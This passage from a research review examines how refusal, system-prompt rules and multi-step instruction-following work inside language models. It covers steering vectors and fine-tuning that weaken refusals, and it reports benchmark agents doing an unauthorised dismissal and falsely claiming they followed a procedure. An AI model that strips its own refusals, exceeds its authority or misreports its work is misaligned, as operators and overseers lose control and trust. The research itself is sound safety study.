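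They interpret this as competition between choosing an answer and refusing. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering one letter's probability has to raise the probability of other tokens. Removing random heads doesn't control for this, because it didn't lower the letter's probability. The competition may therefore be only over the first word of the reply. A single-letter reply can't also contain a refusal, but the internet provider's assistant can decline to give legal advice inside a valid JSON object.

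*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering towards JSON output also lowered refusal rates on harmful requests in every model tested, though by less than steering towards compliance in general. JSON output and refusal may share mechanisms, or the JSON steering vector may happen to include a component that suppresses refusal.

Two studies of steering vectors help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector only partly restored a model's safety, so the interference isn't confined to that one direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead optimised the direction to remove so that the model stayed safe and the steering vector kept its intended effect. If the same method works on JSON vectors, the loss of refusals is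 a side effect of those vectors and isn't necessary for producing JSON.

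## Recognising harm, declining, and the influence of system rules

To decline a request for help with building a bomb, a model may first recognise that the request is harmful and then decide not to help. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction could represent either the recognition or the decision. Similarly, an operator's system rule to put safety first might change which requests the model recognises as harmful, or only how readily it declines.

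### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. They suspected that these markers contribute to refusal, because a model sometimes stopped refusing a harmful request when they left the markers out.

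They used the model's mistakes to find out what each position represents, since harmfulness and refusal diverge only when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Harmful requests that the model answered were represented like other harmful requests at the end of the request, but like other answered requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it refused were represented like other harmless requests at the first position and like other refused requests at the second. The end of the request therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the end of the prompt mainly reflects whether the model will refuse.

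The *harmfulness direction* is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the first position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the two directions have different roles.

### Asking the model about harm

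Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different words. They described what a user wanted and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm should produce a word that normally signals acceptance. These are their two examples:

| The user wants to make | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
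|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly". A push towards refusing should have favoured "No", so this is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of harm.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. The unchanged "No" about the cake may not show that the model still judged it harmless, because the direction also produced "No" about the bomb, and it's unlikely that the model had come to judge a bomb harmless. The direction may simply promote words that express refusal, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. If so, the answer about the cake reveals little about the model's judgement. Asking for "A" or "B" instead would avoid this problem.

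### What held up in other models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the steering test in two newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result did not reproduce in a stricter version of the test, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same size. In that version, adding the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's answers and moved them slightly towards "safe", so the causal evidence in this follow-up comes from Qwen alone.

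Models also differ in how closely refusal is tied to moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and swapped parts of their activations. In OLMo-3 7B, swapping up to 16 directions that represent moral content reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral-judgement signal, but only 24% of its effect on the refusal signal. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals thus seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and little on the model's other moral knowledge, although with 42 pairs the contrast between judgement and refusal was statistically uncertain.

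In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo, ablating the refusal direction changed the corresponding score by only two points. A clean separation between judging and declining in one model family may therefore not hold in another.

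The separation also depends on depth. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. They found similar structure in five model families. They computed the two directions from the same requests but at different tokens, so the difference in position could partly explain the low similarity in late layers. But they also computed both directions from the model's answers, and at layer 27 each still resembled its counterpart from the prompt, so a change of position is not enough by itself to make two directions dissimilar.

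These results suggest that recognising harm and declining share a signal in the middle of the network and separate later. An intervention in the middle layers could easily affect both, even if one in later layers affects only the decision to decline.

### Refusal and the adopted persona

A model's refusals also depend on the character it adopts. Zhong and Li (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, 2026) computed a "compliant persona" direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from the contrast between system prompts that encouraged compliance and ones that discouraged it. They tested its effect on 313 harmful requests.

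| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona direction added, then removed | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction added, random direction removed | 1.6% | 32.3% |

With the persona direction added, Llama complied in 42% of its responses and was incoherent or otherwise degenerate in 56%, so many of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

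Zhong and Li conclude that the network computes refusal first and the persona then determines whether the model expresses it. Adding the refusal direction early in the network hardly restored Llama's refusals (2.6%), while adding it late raised them to between 43% and 66%. But they added the persona direction between those two points, so it could have overridden the early signal no matter where the network normally represents persona.

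The near-complete recovery in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li removed the persona direction immediately after adding it, which largely undid the addition. Removing it slightly later still restored refusals to 85.9% in Llama. This is better evidence that the loss of refusals depended on that direction, but it doesn't show that persona controls refusal when nobody is steering the model.

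The study is still relevant to system rules because the persona direction came from system prompts, which carry an operator's instructions. It shows that this direction can prevent refusals without being the reverse of the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Because these values are negative, a strong push along the persona direction would still cancel some of the refusal signal.

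### Discriminability and response bias

If a system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at distinguishing them from benign ones, or it may just refuse more requests of every kind. *Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities. It assumes that each request produces evidence of harm and that the model declines when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies between requests but is higher on average for harmful ones.

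*Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for harmful requests and the average for benign ones, in standard deviations. *Response bias* is the tendency to decline regardless of harm, and depends on the threshold. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of request, then

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of benign requests refused)

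and a common measure of bias is

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of benign requests refused)].

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones. After a change to its system prompt, it refuses 98% and 60%, respectively. The table compares this change with one that raises only the refusal rate for harmful requests.

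| | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90% | 30% | 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.80 | −0.38 |
| More refusals of both | 98% | 60% | 2.05 − 0.25 = 1.80 | −1.15 |
| More refusals of harmful requests only | 98% | 30% | 2.05 + 0.52 = 2.57 | −0.76 |

In the second row, d′ is still about 1.8, so only the bias has changed. A test that used only harmful requests would give the second and third rows the same score.

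### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this analysis to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts that combined eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, with three levels of detail and three wordings. They tested ten open models on 600 harmful and 250 safe requests under every prompt. They tested the other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests.

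More detailed prompts made the models readier to refuse, but had no significant effect on d′.

| Detail in the system prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague priority | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit conditions and a default for unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The choice of priority also affected bias. In all 13 models, c was lower when the prompt prioritised refusing (0.302 on average) than when it prioritised answering (0.553). At these averages, a model with a d′ of 2.37 would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones when the prompt prioritised refusing, compared with 74% and 4% when it prioritised answering.

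The priority also had some effect on discriminability, with d′ ranging from 2.25 for prompts about relying on evidence to 2.46 for prompts about answering directly, a difference of 0.21. The change in c was 0.25, but c is half the sum of two z values, while d′ is their difference, so c has to be doubled to compare the two. This makes the change in bias 0.50, a little over twice the change in discriminability. For the level of detail, the corresponding ratio is about five.

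Discriminability (d′) varied far more between models than it did with changes in the prompt. Among the ten open models, average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Prompts still affected bias more than discriminability when Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded the three proprietary models. The proprietary models' individual scores deserve less weight because a comparison restricted to the same 28 requests included only eight harmful ones.

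The measure also counts only explicit refusals, so a model that met every harmful request with a safe alternative would have a low d′ even if it distinguished harmful from benign requests perfectly. When prompts encouraged clarifying questions, these rose from 32% to 47% of responses, which may partly explain why those prompts had a fairly low d′ of 2.28. The judge that classified the responses also missed most safe alternatives, recognising only five of the 27 that a human rater identified, compared with 18 of 21 refusals.

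### Whether the prompt changes recognition

Because d′ measures how closely a model's refusals track harm, a stable d′ doesn't prove that the model's recognition of harm stayed the same. A system prompt could raise d′ by strengthening the link between recognition and refusal, without improving recognition.

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined the activations of eight older chat models with 7 billion parameters, using 100 pairs of similar questions. One question in each pair was harmful and the other harmless, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The activations separated most harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding any of three safety prompts moved the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, generally towards refusal, but didn't noticeably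 improve the separation.

This agrees with the finding that system prompts mainly change bias. But Zheng and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the decision to refuse more than harmfulness. The safety prompts might have changed the recognition of harm at the end of the request without visibly affecting activations at that later token. There was also little room for the separation to improve.

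Their behavioural results include both kinds of change. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, Vicuna's refusals rose from 79% to 95% on harmful questions and from 1% to 8% on harmless ones. After a standard correction for rates near 0% or 100%, d′ is about 3.0 with and without the prompt, so the prompt changed only the bias. Orca 2's refusals rose from 46% to 98% on harmful questions and from 0% to 4% on harmless ones, so d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.7.

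These values are rough because Zheng and colleagues used different methods to identify refusals of harmful and harmless questions. But the increase for Orca 2 is large, and it occurred without a noticeable improvement in internal separation. Perhaps Orca 2 already recognised the harmful questions but often failed to refuse them until it was prompted to.

### How far the link with system rules goes

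System prompts and safety training can thus influence the same decision to decline, and a prompt can do so without a clear change in what the model recognises as harmful. Obeying system rules and refusing therefore overlap, but this doesn't prove that they rest on one mechanism. The prompt and the training could affect the decision through separate mechanisms, in which case disabling one would leave the other working.

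Following a specific rule also takes more than general caution. The internet provider's assistant has to recognise and decline questions about legal advice, most of which are harmless, but still answer questions about bills. If the rule only lowered a general threshold for refusing, the assistant would decline more billing questions too. A rule that worked would have to raise d′, measured with legal questions as the ones to decline, because without the rule the model has little reason to treat the two kinds of question differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested prompts that set broad priorities and didn't forbid an otherwise harmless subject, so their result may not extend to rules that do.

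Steering could test for a shared mechanism more directly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a direction that made Llama 3.1 8B follow the system prompt more often when it conflicted with the user over the form of an answer. Researchers could add that direction while a user presses for legal advice that the system prompt forbids. If the model declined the legal questions more often but still answered the billing questions, and this effect disappeared when the rule was removed, format rules and refusal rules would probably share a signal of the system's authority. If the model declined both kinds of question more often, the direction would only have made it more inclined to refuse.

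## Many instructions, long tasks and written reasoning

Models might fail long tasks more often than short ones even if both need the same abilities, because rare errors compound. A model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, with independent failures, follows all ten only about 60% of the time. If multi-step adherence is only repeated single-step compliance, success rates should match this kind of calculation. A much lower rate would mean that something else goes wrong as instructions or steps add up.

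Suppose the internet provider's assistant has to correct ten invoices and report on each in JSON. It may make occasional *slips* at a constant rate, the only errors the calculation above allows for. It may *forget*, so that by the eighth invoice the JSON rule no longer affects its replies. It may face a *conflict*, such as a note in an invoice to reply in plain text. Or it may *plan* badly and file a correction before opening the invoice.

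### Ten instructions in one prompt

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on two benchmarks. ManyIFEval adds one to ten compatible instructions, mostly familiar from IFEval, to each of 216 writing tasks. StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules to each of 500 Python problems. The underlying tasks stay the same as the instructions increase, so a decline in performance can't be due to harder tasks.

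The table shows the share of ten-instruction ManyIFEval prompts in which a model followed every instruction, alongside two predictions of that share. The first prediction is the model's success rate on single-instruction prompts raised to the tenth power. The second is its average success rate per instruction on ten-instruction prompts, also raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Predicted from one-instruction prompts | Predicted from ten-instruction prompts | Observed |
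|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 5% | 4% |

All five models fall below the first prediction and come close to the second. Harada and colleagues found the same when they multiplied separate rates for each type of instruction. Their predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 points on average when the rates came from single-instruction prompts, but by only 2 when the rates came from ten-instruction prompts. Failures on different instructions are therefore nearly independent, but each failure becomes more likely when there are more instructions.

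This near-independence is also evidence against the constraints sharing a process that sometimes fails. If GPT-4o occasionally ignored its instructions altogether, its failures would cluster in a few answers. In the extreme case, a model that follows each instruction 85% of the time would follow all ten in 85% of its answers, but GPT-4o did so in 21%. Some clustering could still be hidden, because pairs of constraints that hinder each other would offset it.

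Harada and colleagues also fitted a logistic model that uses only the number of instructions to predict whether a model will follow all of them. It assumes that each added instruction lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. On held-out prompts, its predictions were off by 2 to 6 points on average. When fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions, it missed the result for ten by 3 points, but when fitted to prompts with up to five, it missed by 15. The model is useful for forecasting but doesn't explain why success declines.

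On StyleMBPP, GPT-4o followed single rules 93% of the time and all six together 68% of the time, close to the 65% predicted from its single-rule rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed single rules 96% of the time but all six only 1% of the time. Most of that drop came from one rule, a limit of 79 characters per line, which Claude followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time when combined with the other five.

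A likely cause is the rule requiring the MIT licence notice. One line of the licence's usual text has 78 characters, and adding "# " to make it a Python comment brings it to 80. A conflict between two particular instructions can therefore produce a result far below the independence prediction, even if the model has no general difficulty following six instructions.

### Keeping to an instruction over many turns

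In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. They took constraints from real users' requests and left out those that models tend to satisfy without being asked. They scored every turn separately, so compounding can't explain a decline.

Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last even when conversations had a single constraint from the start. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when up to three were added one at a time. The 63% drop overstates the effect of adding constraints gradually, because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But even after the third constraint was added, accuracy was lower than in the conversations that had three from the start.

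When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation, but then fell faster than it had after the first turn. A long conversation therefore doesn't by itself prevent a model from following an instruction it has just received, but it probably makes the instruction harder to retain.

For models with a short context limit, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, which could delete the constraint. Dropping turns doesn't explain the whole decline, because accuracy still fell by 27% in conversations that mixed additions and replacements, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, lost at most 12% in the easier settings but 40% when constraints accumulated.

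Forgetting is also distinct from a general weakness with long texts. *FronTalk* (2026), which tests website building over several turns, found forgetting even in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both handle long contexts relatively well.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tracked individual rules in four models. As the conversation grew, three of them became less likely to follow a prohibition but kept including required phrases, while the fourth continued to follow both kinds of rule. One possible reason for the difference is that a required phrase also appears in the model's earlier replies, where it serves as a reminder, while following a prohibition leaves no text to copy.

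Refusal may depend less on memory than following system rules does, since a refusal learned in training doesn't require the model to remember an instruction from earlier in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that when software condenses an agent's history to save space, rules specific to one organisation tend to lose their effect, while safety norms the model would uphold anyway survive.

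### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a long task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. The instruction was the same at every turn, and the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total.

If accuracy per step is constant at *p* and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success falls to *s* after about

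number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while a model that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. Small differences in single-step accuracy can therefore look like a large difference in the ability to handle long tasks.

But accuracy wasn't constant. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect at the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models, including the large ones, became less accurate as the researchers inserted more wrong answers.

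The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. It violates the independence assumption because one error makes the next more likely. If the effect extends to output constraints, a single prose reply from the provider's assistant could make later prose replies more likely. It could also help explain the recovery in *SEQUOR*, because a model has not yet broken a constraint it has just received. However, the experiment used wrong totals and didn't test broken rules.

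When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If errors were independent, this would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

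*LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long reasoning tasks to execution rather than planning. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, however, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. They analyzed more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

These findings are compatible, because Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, while Wang and colleagues' agents had to make their own. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' study how much each cause contributes, because its categories overlap. An agent that loses a constraint and then plans without it counts under both forgetting and planning. The researchers also used a language model to assign the categories, and checked its judgements against human ones on only 40 runs.

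### Agents working under a rulebook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks has its own version of a handbook, so a model can't rely on a policy it remembers. Programs check an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent took actions that the handbook forbids. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of runs, and most leading models did so in fewer than 25%.

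Independent failures don't explain these scores well. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting met every criterion in 21.9% of runs. If each run had 12.7 equally difficult criteria and failures were independent, that score would imply that the model met each criterion about 89% of the time and missed at most one in about 57% of runs. It actually missed at most one in about 46%. GPT-5.5 met every criterion in almost the same share of runs but missed at most one in about 32%.

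Failures therefore cluster here, unlike in ManyIFEval. One wrong decision can break several criteria at once. Some tasks are also harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.

Panavas and colleagues examined failed runs that illustrate such decisions. In one task, the handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people, but a vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run they examined. In one run, it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. The search shows that it had retained the rule, so this looks like a failure to rank the handbook above the email, similar to the failures in conflicts between system and user instructions.

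Another failure was a mistake partway through an otherwise correct procedure. A handbook required a manager to approve any item over $5,000, and an analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, but mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item. Gemini 3.5 Flash skipped a necessary step. It submitted an insurance request without opening a laboratory report that was one day too old, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

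Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook acts as one more source of information, whose influence fades with distance. Their examples fit this only partly, since the agents often found and quoted the relevant rule. Kariyappa and Suh showed that distance can matter by placing more text between a system rule and the request that contradicted it, but *HANDBOOK.md* doesn't vary distance separately.

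Omitted steps were also common in *MANTRA* (2026), which tested six models on 285 tasks governed by written procedures. In 76% of failed checks, the run lacked a necessary tool call. The agent might have forgotten the requirement or never included it in its plan. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a clearer sign of forgetting, in which agents identify a requirement early and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug.

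A second check of the rules can prevent some of these failures. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a separate verifier that reads the conversation and the company's policy and tells the agent what to correct. On simulated airline tasks, the verifier raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also improved reliability more than having the agent check itself.

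### Instructions about the reasoning itself

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open models could follow an instruction in the reasoning they write before answering. They paired 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with six types of constraint. In a second condition, the model had to explain its reasoning in the visible answer and apply the same constraint there. The models complied 57.3% of the time in the answer but only 15.6% in the reasoning before it.

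The gap depended on the constraint. Every model reasoned in the requested language at least 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. No model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capital letters when asked, although GPT-OSS-120B wrote its answers in JSON 75% of the time when asked to.

A lack of skill can't explain this, because the same models could meet the same constraints in the answers that followed. Kwon and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and puts little weight on the text that leads to them. The models may also have taken "format your reasoning" to refer to their visible explanation. In either case, whether a model follows a constraint can depend as much on where the constraint applies as on what it requires.

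Difficulty may also play a part. In all six models, the reasoning followed instructions more often on question sets that were easier for the model. The average correlation was 0.78, though each correlation rests on only five sets. The relationship remained positive after the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning.

Telling models that their reasoning had broken the instruction and letting them try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples raised its compliance from 11% to 27%.

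### When reasoning lowers compliance

Written reasoning can also make the final answer follow instructions less closely. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked models to reason step by step before answering prompts from IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench instructions combine several dependent constraints. Thirteen of 14 models did worse on IFEval than without the reasoning, and all did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

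Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and neglected a simple limit, or added a helpful remark that broke a rule. For example, a model told to answer only in a foreign language might add an English translation.

Li and colleagues propose that reasoning draws attention away from the constraint. They measured the average attention weight on the constraint's words while the model wrote its answer. This weight usually fell after reasoning, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell further when reasoning made compliance worse.

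The overall fall in attention to the constraint is weak evidence, because each head's attention weights must add up to 1. If a head always spreads its attention evenly, then adding 300 tokens of reasoning to a 100-token prompt cuts each constraint token's share to a quarter, even if the model treats the constraint no differently. The larger fall in failed cases is more informative, especially since the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with compliance. But Li and colleagues didn't restore the lost attention to see whether compliance recovered.

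They tested four remedies:

| Remedy | Result compared with always reasoning |
|---|---|
| Show corrected examples in the prompt | Mixed, with large losses in several Llama models |
| Ask the model to review and revise its answer | Better for 11 of 14 models on IFEval, worse for 10 of 14 on ComplexBench |
| Let the model decide whether to reason | Better for 10 of 14 on IFEval and for all on ComplexBench |
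| Train a separate classifier to decide | Better for nearly all models on both |

These comparisons overstate how useful the remedies are. On IFEval, most models still scored lower with the classifier than without reasoning. Llama 3 8B, for example, recovered to 69.7% with the classifier but had scored 75.2% when it answered directly. Review and revision sometimes raised scores above those for direct answers, as with Qwen2.5 7B, which improved from 63.6% to 74.3%.

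The losses are also smaller or absent in some models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its built-in reasoning and 90.2% with it. In *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash broke its operators' rules 1,094 times over 600 queries with reasoning on and 1,202 times with it off. On ManyIFEval, o3-mini followed all ten instructions 53% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 78% at its highest. Reasoning could help by letting a model go through the instructions one by one before it writes the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 does on that benchmark.

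### Whether multi-step adherence is a separate ability

Following instructions over many steps is best explained as single-step compliance combined with memory, planning and the ranking of instructions. Models can follow a new constraint late in a conversation, and large ones can carry out a simple instruction at turn 100 if their earlier answers are correct. Both results suggest that models can still follow single instructions when long tasks go wrong, and that they fail because of what they remember, copy from their own replies or decide to do next.

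This account explains the decline in ManyIFEval less well. All ten instructions are in one short prompt, so the task requires little memory and no long plan. Keeping track of several requirements at once may be another skill, and the gains from reasoning through them one by one support this. But GPT-4o's per-rule accuracy on StyleMBPP did not fall as rules were added, so the difficulty may come from particular combinations of instructions.

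A shortfall would be evidence for a separate ability if it remained after researchers restated the rules at every step, supplied the plan, removed conflicts and corrected earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues came closest to these conditions, and in their largest models the shortfall had almost disappeared by turn 100.

Almost all the evidence is about behaviour. When an agent stops writing JSON at the eighth invoice, its activations may no longer represent the rule, or the network may still represent it without acting on it, as probing showed in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B for constraints in shorter prompts.

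## Fine-tuning that weakens refusal and spares other abilities

If training changed instruction-following as a whole, fine-tuning that weakened refusal should also weaken format compliance and obedience to system rules. Researchers can check this because companies often fine-tune finished chat models on their own data. For example, an internet provider might train its assistant on harmless old support conversations. The assistant might then explain bills better but also start answering dangerous requests it used to decline.

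### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

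| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might weaken refusal because the models forget their safety training, or because training them to be helpful works against training them to be harmless, but they didn't test either explanation.

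### Instruction-style and task-style data

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned seven chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. Three were instruction-style datasets of answers to varied requests (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two were task-style datasets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, for a total of 105 runs.

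These runs used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. Learning a separate correction for each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 table would take about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead learns two narrow tables, here 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and multiplies them to get the correction, which takes about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

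Cao and colleagues counted a run as weakening refusal if the model's rate of compliance with their 288 harmful test requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The medians below for the two task-style datasets come from their figures for individual runs.

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
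| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | 3 of 21 | About 0 |
| MedQA | 0 of 21 | About −1 point |

All three GSM8K exceptions came from OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. The effects of the instruction-style data also varied widely between models. Code-Alpaca never raised Gemma-3-12B's harmful compliance by more than the 10-point threshold, but it raised Ministral-8B's from 24% to as much as 92%.

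Results varied even when the model and data stayed the same. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. Someone who ran this experiment only once could have concluded either that the data were safe or that they did serious damage.

LoRA also limited how much refusal weakened. When Cao and colleagues instead updated all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the instruction-style datasets, the models complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests.

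The type of data isn't a reliable guide in other settings. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 examples to teach a version of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests. After LoRA training with three passes through 5,000 GSM8K mathematics problems, the model gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues' runs used a single pass through 1,600 examples. Either the longer training or a less robust starting model could explain the difference in results.

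### Harmfulness stays readable inside the model

A model that stops refusing may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the fine-tuned versions. The 138 fine-tuned versions included 15 LoRA runs of a mixture-of-experts model and the 18 runs that updated all the weights.

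They read the activations at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had linked to recognising harm and to refusing. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including the Ministral model that complied with 92% of the harmful requests.

At the last token before the answer, the harmful and harmless requests moved closer together. Cao and colleagues measured the distance between them with d′, this time calculated from the probe's scores rather than from refusals. In runs that weakened refusal, a median of 38% of the original distance remained, compared with 87% in the other runs. The harmless requests stayed where they were and the harmful ones moved towards them. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer moved furthest.

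The near-perfect scores are partly due to the test requests, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. On requests from new sources, even the original models' probes were less accurate (0.83 to 0.96 at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones). In runs that weakened refusal, the probes kept 84% of the original distance at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The models therefore kept most, but not all, of their ability to recognize harm.

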